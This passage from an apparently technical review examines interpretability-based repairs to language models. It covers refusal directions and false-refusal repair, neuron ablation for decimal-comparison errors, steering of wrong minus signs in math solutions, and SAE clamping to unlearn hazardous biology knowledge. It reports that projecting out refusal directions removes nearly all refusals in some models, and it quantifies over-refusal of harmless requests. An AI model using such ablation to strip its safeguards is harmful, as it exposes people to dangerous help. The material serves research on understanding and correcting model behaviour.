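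*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026) instead divided refusals by their reasons. Its eleven categories include hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The researchers computed a direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B. The directions for categories of harm were similar. For example, those for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.917. The direction for incomplete requests was nearly perpendicular to those for general safety (0.127) and false refusals (−0.062).

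The researchers then steered along each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the original model refused half of each group. With strong steering along any of the eleven directions, Gemma refused at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction for humanizing questions produced reminders that the model is not a person.

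The researchers conclude that steering acts as a single control for refusal, even though the directions differ. At full strength, however, the model refuses nearly every prompt, so differences between the directions' effects would be hard to see. The researchers report similar trade-offs at lower strengths, but refusals increased more gradually for the categories unrelated to safety. The different directions may have similar effects because they act largely through the same features. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each category, and at one layer 591 features appeared on all eleven lists.

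Removing directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, projecting out the direction for hate speech or for crime eliminated refusals on the test. In Llama-3.1, removing the crime direction only lowered refusals from 50% to 42% on harmful prompts and from 50% to 40% on harmless ones, whereas Arditi and colleagues measured a near-total loss of refusals in Llama-3 8B. The 2026 researchers suggest that Llama-3.1 has redundant paths to refusal. But part of the difference may come from the method, because they took their directions from a fixed place in the network, while Arditi and colleagues selected the most effective of many candidates.

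### Repairing false refusals

A repair has to make the model refuse fewer harmless requests without making it answer more harmful ones. Wang and colleagues attempted this by computing a direction from harmless requests that sound dangerous and that the model refuses. This direction was not specific enough on its own. Removing it from Llama-2 7B raised the share of these requests that the model answered from 14.8% to 100%, but also raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 2.3% to 46.1%.

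The directions for justified and false refusals overlap, so Wang and colleagues subtracted the overlap from the false-refusal direction before removing it from the model's activations. Suppose the direction for justified refusals is t = (1, 0), the direction for false ones is f = (0.6, 0.8), and a toy model refuses when the two coordinates of its activation add up to more than 1.5. A harmful request gives (2, 0) and a falsely refused one gives (1.2, 1.6), so the model refuses both. Projecting out f turns the harmful request into (1.28, −0.96), which adds up to 0.32, and the model answers it. Projecting t out of f first gives a corrected direction perpendicular to t, which is (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) at length 1. Projecting out this corrected direction leaves the harmful request at (2, 0), which the model still refuses, and turns the falsely refused request into (1.2, 0), which it now answers.

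The correction also limits which false refusals the repair can fix. A harmless request that triggered refusal more strongly, at (1.8, 2.4), would become (1.8, 0), and the model would still refuse it, because the repair leaves in place whatever false refusals share with justified ones.

With the corrected direction, Llama-2 7B answered 3.1% of harmful requests instead of 46.1%, and it answered 65.6% of the harmless ones that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues then tested the repair on five models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage before and after. The first two result columns show how many harmless requests the models answered from OR-Bench-Hard and from a difficult part of XSTest. The examples used to compute the direction also came from OR-Bench-Hard, not from XSTest.

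| Model | OR-Bench-Hard answered | XSTest answered | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 3.2 → 2.3 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 3.1 → 6.1 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 1.6 → 5.4 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 1.6 → 2.3 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 2.3 → 0.8 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

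For Llama-2 7B, the paper elsewhere gives 57.6% instead of 42.4% on XSTest, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

The repair had little effect on general ability. Scores fell by at most 0.8 points on MMLU and 1.1 on ARC, a set of school science questions. But the models still refused many harmless requests. Llama-2 70B refused about 70% of those in OR-Bench-Hard even after the repair. Gains were smaller on requests from other sources. On OKTest, a third set of harmless questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6.

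The models kept most of their justified refusals, but the results don't establish that these refusals were unaffected. On a separate set of 100 harmful requests, three models each answered two more than before, and the other two answered the same number. An increase of two requests could easily be chance, so a larger test would be needed to tell a small loss of safety from none.

Wang and colleagues also compared their single-direction repair with SCAN, an earlier method that uses a classifier to decide when to steer a model away from refusal. On Llama-2 7B, SCAN's developers reported answers to 91.8% of the safe questions in XSTest, compared with 85.2% for the repair. But SCAN also answered 6.5% of the unsafe questions, while the repair answered none, and SCAN's MMLU score was lower (40.5 versus 47.2).

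An engineer can subtract only part of the overlap, which makes the model more permissive. Wang and colleagues tried this with a cook's question about cutting the heads off fish. With the full overlap subtracted, Llama-2 7B refused because this was unsafe and unhygienic. With 80% subtracted, it advised against it because it could harm the fish's health. With 60%, it gave instructions. Subtracting less also made the models answer more harmful requests, although Llama-2 13B still answered only a small share of them. No specification sets the right amount, so someone has to decide how many harmful answers to risk to get the model to answer more harmless requests.

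The 2026 study was meant to understand refusal, but one of its results looks better than this deliberate repair. On the 200 test prompts, removing the direction for humanizing questions lowered Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to zero, while its refusals of harmful ones fell only from 50% to 45%. In Llama-3.1, refusals of harmless prompts also fell to zero, and refusals of harmful ones rose to 64%. Removing the direction computed from false refusals worked much worse, although it sounds like the obvious target. It eliminated nearly all of Gemma's refusals, justified or not, and left Llama-3.1 refusing 49% of harmless prompts.

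The researchers take the refusals that remained in Gemma as a sign that such directions only partly match the mechanism for safety refusals. That would explain why the model kept its justified refusals, but not why the false ones disappeared so completely. Before using the humanizing direction as a repair, an engineer would need to find out which harmless requests depend on it and whether the result holds on prompts chosen without regard to the original model's answers.

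## Correcting isolated errors in decimals and signs

Arithmetic problems have definite correct answers, whereas no specification settles which requests a model should refuse. Whatever the context, 9.8 is larger than 9.11, and a calculation with a wrong minus sign is wrong. An engineer who repairs an arithmetic error can therefore check, case by case, whether a change helped or did harm.

### Neurons for Bible verses

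In 2024, several chat models answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, a kind of comparison that leading models now routinely get right. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used this error to demonstrate Monitor, a tool for inspecting the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When a user selects some text, Monitor shows groups of neurons that were active on it or that attribution identifies as influential. The groups are based on short descriptions that a second model wrote for every neuron in Llama. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) reports that these descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

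For the two decimals, Monitor showed neurons whose descriptions mentioned the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. The Bible neurons may help explain the error. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that partly treats the decimals as verse numbers might rank 9.11 higher. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitor*, tested this on 1,280 similar comparisons. The unmodified model got 55% right, barely better than guessing. When they zeroed 500 neurons matched to "bible verses", about 0.1% of the model's neurons, accuracy rose to 76%. Zeroing random sets of neurons left accuracy between 54% and 57%, so the improvement depended on which neurons were zeroed.

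On balance, the edit corrected about 269 of 576 wrong answers, a little under half. Meng and colleagues caution that the result has other possible explanations. For instance, the neurons might respond to any two numbers with punctuation between them, which would include dates and software versions as well as verses. They also caution that they found and tested the neurons on the same small set of comparisons. This tends to make a repair look better than it would on new ones. For a second, combined set of neurons, the paper gives slightly different accuracies, 0.79 in the table and 77% in the text.

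All these scores are for decimal comparisons, so they don't measure what else the model lost when 500 neurons were ablated. Questions about the Bible would be an obvious test.

In the conference talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presented the decimal error as one of several puzzling behaviors that Monitor had helped researchers understand. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the chosen neurons contributed to the errors. The explanation that they did so because the model confused decimals with verses relies on the neurons' descriptions, and a description can accurately identify the texts that activate a neuron without explaining what the neuron does in arithmetic.

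Monitor also makes this kind of repair very easy to attempt. A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter announcing the lab, reported that the model answered zero when asked how many r's are in "berry". The reader found active neurons related to currency, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed them. The model then correctly answered two. This was only one question about one word, though, and suppressing the neurons may only have made a small difference between two answers that were already almost equally likely.

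### Copying attention from a prompt that works

The decimal error also depends on how the question is formatted. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked the same Llama model whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model always chose 9.11 when the question had "Q:" before it and "A:" after it, but always chose 9.8 when it had only "Answer:" after it.

This contrast let Sandoval use activation patching, which here meant copying activations from the working format into the failing one. Copying a layer's full output, at any of several layers near the end of the network, produced strings of slashes and colons. Copying only the attention output worked, but only at layer 10 of 32, where the failing format then gave the right answer in all 1,000 runs. Copying in the other direction made the working format fail just as reliably.

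The thousand runs are much weaker evidence than they appear because they are essentially one trial repeated. Sandoval fixed the random seed, processed one prompt at a time, and set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most probable next token. With those settings, every run should give the same output. The reported 95% confidence interval, from 99.7% to 100%, was calculated as if the runs were 1,000 independent trials.

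Tests on other numbers would provide independent evidence, and Sandoval tried five pairs. The model already compared three of them correctly in the failing format (8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, 3.4 and 3.25), so they needed no repair. The other two did need it, and the repair always worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but never for 10.9 and 10.11. It therefore succeeded on one of the two pairs that needed it, although Sandoval claims success on 80% of pairs.

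Sandoval suggests that the model splits two-digit numbers into tokens differently. But the working format also gave an unclear answer for 10.9 and 10.11, so there may have been no correct computation to copy, which the method requires. An operator who can run the question in a format that works could use that answer instead of changing the other run.

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval reports that any eight even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, that seven are not, and that odd-numbered heads never help. This claim needs strong evidence because head numbers are arbitrary labels. Swapping heads 0 and 1, along with their weights, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no evident reason for training to sort heads by whether their numbers are odd or even.

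The evidence is inconsistent. One figure shows each even head succeeding 100% of the time on its own, which contradicts the threshold of eight. Sandoval also describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. Sixteen heads have 65,535 non-empty combinations, so testing both groups would require about 6.6 million runs, but the paper reports a little over 3,000 trials in total and four to five hours of computing time. The paper also describes two different interventions, sometimes copying the heads' outputs and sometimes copying their attention weights, which determine how much each position reads from the others. An appendix lists the failing question-and-answer format as the one that works. The repair of 9.8 and 9.11 may well be real, but the division between even and odd heads needs an independent replication before anyone builds on it.

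In the same paper, Sandoval also tried steering eight neurons that were more active in the chat format, where the model usually failed too. Steering them toward their values in the working format never fixed the answer. Sandoval concludes that the fault is too entangled with correct processing for steering to remove. But most of these neurons had nearly the same activation in both formats, so the steering vector was close to zero and would have had little effect even if the neurons mattered.

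In the paper, Sandoval reports that 60% of the attention pattern had to be copied for the repair to work, and he reports no test of overall performance. The university's summary, NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, instead credits the repair with a 60% improvement in accuracy and no effect on overall performance.

### One wrong sign in a long calculation

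*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on errors in written mathematics. It studied 3,253 solutions by five open models: Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

One task was to find the determinant of a 4×4 grid of numbers. The usual method multiplies each number in the top row by the determinant of a smaller grid, then combines the four results with alternating signs, starting with plus. In one case, Qwen correctly found the third smaller determinant, 30, and the number that multiplies it, −4. It should then have added −4 × 30, or −120, but it wrote a minus instead of a plus, so the term became +120. The rest of the calculation was correct, but this error made the final answer 323 instead of 83.

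The other task was integration by parts, a calculus technique that uses the rule ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du. Each use of the rule introduces another minus sign, and the model can lose track of it.

Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes. On LinAlg-Bench, the linear-algebra benchmark that supplied the first determinant problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no sign errors, while the four weakest of the ten models made 82% of all sign errors. Llama and Qwen were among those four, but researchers can inspect their internals.

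For every solution, Agarwal and colleagues replayed the model's own text up to the token just before the sign in question. They then measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit (the raw score a model converts into a probability) minus the opposite sign's logit. A lead of 2 makes the written sign about 7.4 times as likely as the opposite sign. If an intervention turns the lead negative, the model would write the opposite sign. The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose layers and settings and kept 2,253 for testing.

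To see where the lead arises, they used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. These figures exclude cases where the final lead was below 2. With those cases excluded, the lead peaked late in 95% of Mistral's determinant errors, compared with only about 52% of all its determinant errors held back for testing.

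Correct signs also mostly peaked late, as did the signs in simple subtractions in every model but Gemma. A late peak therefore shows when models settle on a sign, right or wrong, rather than where errors in particular arise.

### Stamps, amplifiers and rescue layers

Within the last quarter, a few MLP layers seemed to contribute most in four of the five models. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much each layer directly added to the written sign's lead over the other sign, separately for solutions where the model wrote a plus and where it wrote a minus. They distinguish three kinds of layer. A stamp pushes toward minus regardless of which sign the model is writing. An amplifier pushes toward the sign the model is writing. A rescue layer pushes back against a stamp.

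Qwen has the clearest case of a layer that pushes toward one sign regardless of which is correct. When Qwen wrongly wrote a minus in a determinant, layer 75 added 1.74 to minus's lead over plus. The layer also pushed toward minus when Qwen wrote a plus, whether wrongly (by 0.72) or correctly. Qwen can still write a plus partly because layer 77 pushes toward plus. Llama's layer 79 instead strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. It added 2.99 to the wrong sign's lead when Llama wrongly wrote a plus and 1.13 when it wrongly wrote a minus.

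The roles weren't always this stable. Gemma's layer 58 acted as a stamp on determinant errors but as an amplifier on correct determinants and in integration. Phi had one stamp layer and one amplifier layer, and Mistral's errors were too ambiguous to classify.

Every stamp the researchers found at their chosen layers favored minus. They suspect this comes from ordinary mathematical writing, where people write "−67" but rarely "+67", though they haven't measured how often each sign appears in training data. In Qwen, the stamp at layer 78 existed before chat training, when it pushed toward minus by 3.44 if the text contained a minus and by 1.23 if it contained a plus. Chat training made it stronger. Wrong minus signs outnumbered wrong plus signs by about two to one across the five models, though not in Gemma.

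Removing parts of the network confirmed that no single part was responsible. Zeroing one attention head never lowered the average lead by more than about 0.5 on the test cases. Removing the sign-related output of a single MLP layer had little effect outside Llama. Removing that output from five layers together had a much larger effect in some models. In Llama's integration errors, this lowered the average lead from 14.6 to 7.5 but changed only one of the 21 wrong signs. Removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by only 0.29.

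### Subtracting "minus"

For the main repair, the researchers needed a direction that distinguishes the two signs. They took the weights a model uses to score the token "−" and subtracted the weights it uses to score "+". After adjusting for the final rescaling step and setting the length to 1, they had a direction d. They then changed the output m of two late MLP layers at the sign's position:

m' = m − α(m·d)d

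With α = 1, this is the projection described earlier. With α = 3, the largest value in the main tests, it reverses the component along d and doubles its size.

The construction uses no information about which signs were correct, so it gives a direction that separates minus from plus, not wrong from right. A toy model shows why that limits the repair. Suppose that earlier layers give minus a lead of e over plus, and a stamp then adds 2. If e = −1 and plus is correct, the total is 1, so the model wrongly writes a minus. Removing the stamp leaves −1, and the model writes the correct plus. If e = 1 and minus is correct, removing the stamp lowers the total from 3 to 1, and the model still writes a minus. In both cases, the model ends up writing the sign that earlier layers favored, so the repair fails when they favored the wrong one.

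If the earlier layers themselves made the mistake, e = 1 although plus is correct. Removing the stamp then leaves a lead of 1 for minus, so the error remains. A dose of α = 3 makes the stamp contribute −4 instead of 2, which brings the total to −3 and corrects the sign. But the same dose also turns a correct minus with e = 1 into a wrong plus, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

This trade-off varied widely across the five models. The table gives the results at α = 3, first for determinants and then for integration, with discovery and test cases pooled.

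| Model | Wrong minus changed to plus | Correct minus changed to plus | Correct plus changed to minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 33/84; 33/61 | 74/126; 64/175 | 6/62; 0/25 |
| Mistral | 62/185; 69/91 | 92/147; 86/114 | 42/53; 79/85 |
| Phi | 6/173; 4/108 | 2/176; 0/130 | 1/23; 0/66 |
| Llama | 42/121; 21/26 | 131/138; 24/24 | 0/72; 0/46 |
| Qwen | 11/39; 13/35 | 66/159; 0/50 | 0/29; no cases |

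An equally strong edit along a random direction changed only one of 923 wrong minus signs, so the effects come from the chosen direction and not from disturbing the layer. What that direction controls is clearest in Llama, where the edit broke 95% of correct minus signs in determinants and all of them in integration, but changed none of the correct plus signs.

Some changes in the first results column were not repairs either. In 9 of Llama's 42 determinant cases and 10 of Mistral's 62, the solution contained a sign error, but the edit reversed a correct sign instead.

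These scores also measure only one token. The researchers held everything before the sign fixed and, in the main tests, did not let the model finish the solution. In a small trial where the model did finish, the results agreed with the main tests, but at high doses the solutions often ended without a readable final answer, so the researchers could not score them at scale. Repairing the Qwen example requires changing the sign at the right place, but the model must also go on to reach 83.

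### What the predictions tested

Agarwal and colleagues wrote down six predictions for each model, each with a numerical threshold for success, before looking at that model's test cases. This guards against choosing the most favorable measurement afterward. They withdrew one threshold before measuring anything, and 23 of the remaining 29 predictions passed.

Three of the 23 passes were correct predictions that interventions on Phi would do almost nothing, so the count overstates how often interventions worked. One Llama pass came from a test the researchers had labeled exploratory. Four of the six failures were near misses in Gemma. The predictions for Gemma named layers 55 and 58, but the test data later pointed to layers 58 and 60. The stronger Gemma results in the table come from layers 58 and 60, so they are less independent of the test data than the other results.

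On the test cases alone, the share of wrong minus signs that the edit changed ranged from 4% to 93%. The highest share was 13 of 14, for Llama integration errors. With so few cases, the lower bound of a 95% confidence interval is about 66%. On the discovery cases, the same edit changed 8 of 12.

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Their results don't support this as a general rule. Qwen has the clearest stamp, but the edit changed a smaller share of its wrong minus signs than in any other model except Phi. Llama, which has the clearest amplifier, had the highest share of all in integration. Llama's correct plus signs are also hard to reconcile with the amplifier account. Reversing an amplifier should weaken a plus as much as a minus, but in determinants the edit changed 29 of 68 wrong plus signs and none of the 72 correct ones.

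### Why Phi barely moved

The study's title is based mainly on the results for Phi. Late peaks appeared in 97% of Phi's determinant errors and 100% of its integration errors (again leaving out those with a weak final lead), which was at least as consistent as in any other model. But the edit changed only 5 of 122 wrong minus signs in the determinant test cases and 3 of 68 in integration.

One reason is that Phi's wrong answers had much larger leads over the right ones. In the discovery cases, its wrong signs in determinants had a median lead of 17.8, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen and less in Mistral. The strongest standard edit typically left about 58% of Phi's lead. For the median case that is about 10.3, which still makes the wrong sign about 30,000 times as likely as the right one. The only two discovery cases that changed had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

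A strong enough edit can repair an error even when the wrong sign has a large lead. Llama's wrong signs in integration had an average lead of 14.6, but the edit changed nearly all the minus signs because it shifted the lead by about 20. In Phi, editing a single layer with α = 12 changed 12 of 57 determinant errors, and editing a different layer with the same α changed 29 of 40 integration errors. Even when the researchers calculated the dose each case needed from its measured response, editing two layers together changed only 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

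The other reason is that many layers help determine the sign Phi writes. About fifteen MLP layers contributed to the lead, and the two that the edit targeted supplied only 19% of the MLPs' total push toward the written sign in determinants and 26% in integration. Disabling all fifteen lowered the average lead by only 1.34 in determinants and strengthened the wrong sign in integration.

This makes it doubtful that Phi was well localized in the sense that matters to an engineer. Agarwal and colleagues measured localization by how often the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network, which for Phi contains ten layers. Phi did very well on that measure but poorly when judged by the share of the push that came from two named layers. The finding therefore fits the earlier result on stored facts, that knowing where information is doesn't tell you where to edit, but part of the gap between the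 two comes from using a coarse measure of location.

An engineer can measure the lead before changing anything, because it is the difference between two of the model's output scores. A large lead suggests that a small edit is unlikely to work. Agarwal and colleagues say that researchers can find out about large leads and redundant layers only by intervening, but that is true only of redundant layers.

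### More signs broken than repaired

On Qwen's determinants, the edit changed 11 of 39 wrong minus signs (28.2%) and 66 of 159 correct ones (41.5%). At these rates, applying it to every minus sign would reduce the number of correct signs unless about 60% or more were wrong to begin with. If, for illustration, 100 of 1,000 minus signs were wrong, the edit would repair about 28 of them and break about 374 of the 900 correct ones, leaving about 554 correct.

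The 28.2% is uncertain because the researchers did not test the edit on every error. They left out wrong solutions whose lead peaked in the first few layers, which removed 63 of Qwen's 102 wrong minus signs in determinants, but they did not filter correct solutions this way. The edit would repair about 11 of the 100 wrong signs if it fixed none of those 63 and about 73 if it fixed all of them, and in either case it would break several times as many correct signs.

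The result for integration is more hopeful in the same model. The edit corrected 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and changed none of 50 correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 signs were wrong, it would correct about 37 of them. But finding no damage in 50 cases is compatible with a true damage rate of about 6%, at which the edit would break 54 of the 900 correct signs. Testing a few hundred more correct solutions would help show whether the edit fixes more signs than it breaks.

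A better repair would act only on wrong signs. Agarwal and colleagues looked for a difference in activations between wrong and correct signs by averaging a layer's activations over correct solutions and copying the average into solutions with errors. When the correct solutions had the same written sign as the errors, this fixed none of 189 Llama errors at layer 77 and 8 at layer 79. They conclude that the layers contain nothing specific to errors that could be replaced. But the test could miss a signal that varies from problem to problem, because an average over many problems can't carry the sign that a particular problem requires.

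They do not show whether another direction separates wrong minus signs from right ones. Without such a direction, an operator would need a separate check to decide when to apply the edit. For these tasks, a program that could check the signs could also compute the answer.

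## Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

The edit to mathematical signs acted on every minus sign, correct or not. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows more selective edits because each feature in its dictionary has both a direction and a rule for when it is active. An engineer can look for a feature that is active almost only on the unwanted material, and intervene only when it is active.

### Writing an activation as a sum of features

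Engineers train an SAE separately from the language model, on activations recorded at one place in it, often the residual stream after a particular layer. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list f of feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the constant vectors b. σ replaces negative values with zero, and in some designs small positive values too. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction v, so ĥ is a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The SAEs in several experiments below have about 16,000 features, of which roughly 60 to 140 are active at a typical token.

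Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, give the quantity that training minimizes as

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero features, and λ sets the penalty for each. Without that penalty, the SAE could weakly activate thousands of features on every input, and none would need to correspond to anything recognizable. Some designs penalize the sum of the activations instead of the number of nonzero features. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

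The SAE's reconstruction ĥ of an activation h is never exact. No edit to the features can change the error ε = h − ĥ, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, so whatever the SAE fails to capture about a concept stays in the model.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the constant b_dec is zero, and two features have the directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). For h = (3.0, 1.1), the encoder gives f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1.5. The decoder returns 2v₁ + 1.5v₂ = (2.9, 1.2), which leaves ε = (0.1, −0.1). To remove the second feature, we set f₂ to 0, decode again to get (2, 0), and add ε back. The result, (2.1, −0.1), keeps the first feature and the leftover exactly as they were. Subtracting 1.5v₂ from h gives the same answer with less work. In general, clamping feature j to a value c means

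h' = h + (c − f_j)v_j

With c = −10, the example becomes (−3.9, −8.1), a vector almost three times as long as the original and pointing somewhere quite different.

Zeroing a feature removes less than projecting out its direction. Here v₂·h = 2.68, so projection would subtract 2.68v₂, while zeroing subtracts only 1.5v₂. The remaining 1.18 comes almost entirely from the first feature, whose direction overlaps with v₂. A later layer that reads along v₂ would still receive a signal.

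### Choosing the features

The usual way to find features to switch off is to compare two collections of text. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so they ran an SAE over texts on that subject and over Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active too often on the Wikipedia text, for example on more than 1% of it, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the weapons-related text.

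Muhamed and colleagues considered how strongly each feature activates as well as how often. They divided each feature's average squared activation on the hazardous text by the same average on Wikipedia, kept the features with the highest ratios, and from those took the ones most active on the hazardous text. They describe this score as a measure of causal influence, citing a theorem with several assumptions, but they compute it only from recorded activations, so by itself it shows only correlation. Selecting features this way worked somewhat better than ranking them by frequency. With the same kind of clamping, accuracy on hazardous questions was 8% lower on average.

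An engineer can also search the features' labels. Like Monitor's neuron descriptions, a label describes the texts that activate a feature, not the effect of changing the feature. The label may also not fit weaker activations, because the model that writes it is typically given only the texts that activate the feature most.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that many proposed features are unreliable targets for debugging. Changing one feature often affects several behaviors, the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and several features can influence the same behavior with no principled way to pick the true cause. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that features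 controlling refusal may also be entangled with a model's general capabilities. If so, the label "refusal" would be correct but incomplete, and changing the feature would also damage those capabilities.

SAEs with more interpretable features are only slightly better for steering a model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares 90 SAEs trained on three models and finds a rank correlation of about 0.298 between how interpretable an SAE is and how well its features steer the model. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers considered only features that strongly changed the model's next-token predictions. They measured steering with AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had originally done worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen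 and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the original comparison was unfair to SAEs.

### Hazardous biology in two small models

Farrell and colleagues tested two chat models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Gemma 2B, the older model, got 44% right, compared with 25% for guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B.

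One question asks why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct option is that human activity exerts selective pressure. The researchers chose a feature that is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. In this question, it was active mainly on the words of the correct option. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. Clamping it to −5 also had little effect. Between −10 and −15, the probability of the right answer began to fall, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong option a probability above 99%. Clamping the feature to values as low as −30 did not reduce performance on unrelated questions.

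Zeroing may have failed because other features overlapped with this one, as in the two-coordinate example, or because the model never needed the feature to answer. In the second case, the negative clamp would change the model's behavior without removing its cause. The encoder only outputs zero or positive values, so the feature never takes the value −20 in normal use.

The model also became certain of a wrong answer, whereas a model that had forgotten about the bats would spread its probability over the four options. The feature was active mainly on the words of the correct option, so the clamp may have changed how the model read that option rather than what it knew about bats. The model failed in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the options. For other questions and features, it failed in 2 to 24 of the orders.

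Zeroing is sometimes useful. *Sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, a course project, reports that ablating a single feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B substantially worsened the model's answers about Harry Potter. This may have worked because there was no later layer to make up for the loss.

Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in the newer model. This reduced its score on the hazardous questions about as much as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. Compared with RMU, clamping did more damage to the model's answers about unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but less to its prediction of ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that SAEs, or the ways of intervening with them, would have to improve to compete with fine-tuning.

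They also tested whether the chosen directions mattered by clamping a random feature whenever a selected feature was active. In the newer model this worked much less well and did more damage to ordinary text prediction, but in the older model it worked just as well. The older model's SAE seems to have served as a detector for biology, and any large enough change to the activations would then have spoiled the answer.

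### Clamping only on a trigger

Farrell and colleagues' method acts on every token where a selected feature is active, even if the rest of the text is harmless. Two replies in 2025 modified the method so that it acts less often.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, noticed that feature activations were rarely exactly zero, so a rule that acts on anything above zero acts too often. Their first method, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly. The second, Refusal Clamp, waits until any selected biology feature passes the threshold and then clamps a different feature, one labeled as related to refusal. They used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, before chat training, and compared raw accuracy on all 1,273 hazardous questions and on harmless questions in four subjects:

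| Version of the model | Hazardous biology correct | Harmless subjects correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp brought the hazardous score close to guessing but lowered the score on the harmless subjects by 3.6 points, while RMU did not lower it. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the hazardous and harmless scores into one, after correcting for guessing, and Refusal Clamp scores slightly higher than RMU (0.82 to 0.81). This compares each method at its best settings, and a difference that small could easily come from the choice of settings.

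The result is stranger because Refusal Clamp set the refusal feature to −500, which should make the model less likely to refuse if the feature's label is accurate. In a small test with optimized nonsense text added to the prompt, both the clamped model and the RMU model produced gibberish. Refusal Clamp probably works by disrupting the model, much as the random features did in the older Gemma.

Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, either intervenes on a whole input or leaves it unchanged. It computes the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If this share is above a threshold, it clamps all the selected features to a large negative value at every token.

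Suppose the threshold is 30%. A 20-token history question that mentions an epidemic might activate a selected feature on 2 tokens (10%), so the model answers normally. The earlier method would have edited those 2 tokens. If a 20-token virology question activates selected features on 9 tokens (45%), the guardrail clamps the features on all 20. The guardrail's precision therefore comes from intervening rarely, since each intervention edits more tokens than the earlier method would.

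Muhamed and colleagues tested it on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using only questions the model had answered correctly in every order. Afterward, the model still got 29.6% of the 522 hazardous biology questions right, compared with 50.0% after RMU and 59.2% with Farrell and colleagues' method. All three versions kept about 99% of the correct answers on other subjects. For each method, the researchers report the setting that lowered the biology score the most while keeping at least 99% of the other correct answers, so they chose the settings using the same questions they used for scoring. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table, which include questions the model had guessed.

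A further comparison isolates the effect of the trigger by choosing features the same way but clamping them without the whole-input check. Strong clamping still removed the hazardous answers, but scores on the other subjects fell, whereas they stayed above 99% with the check.

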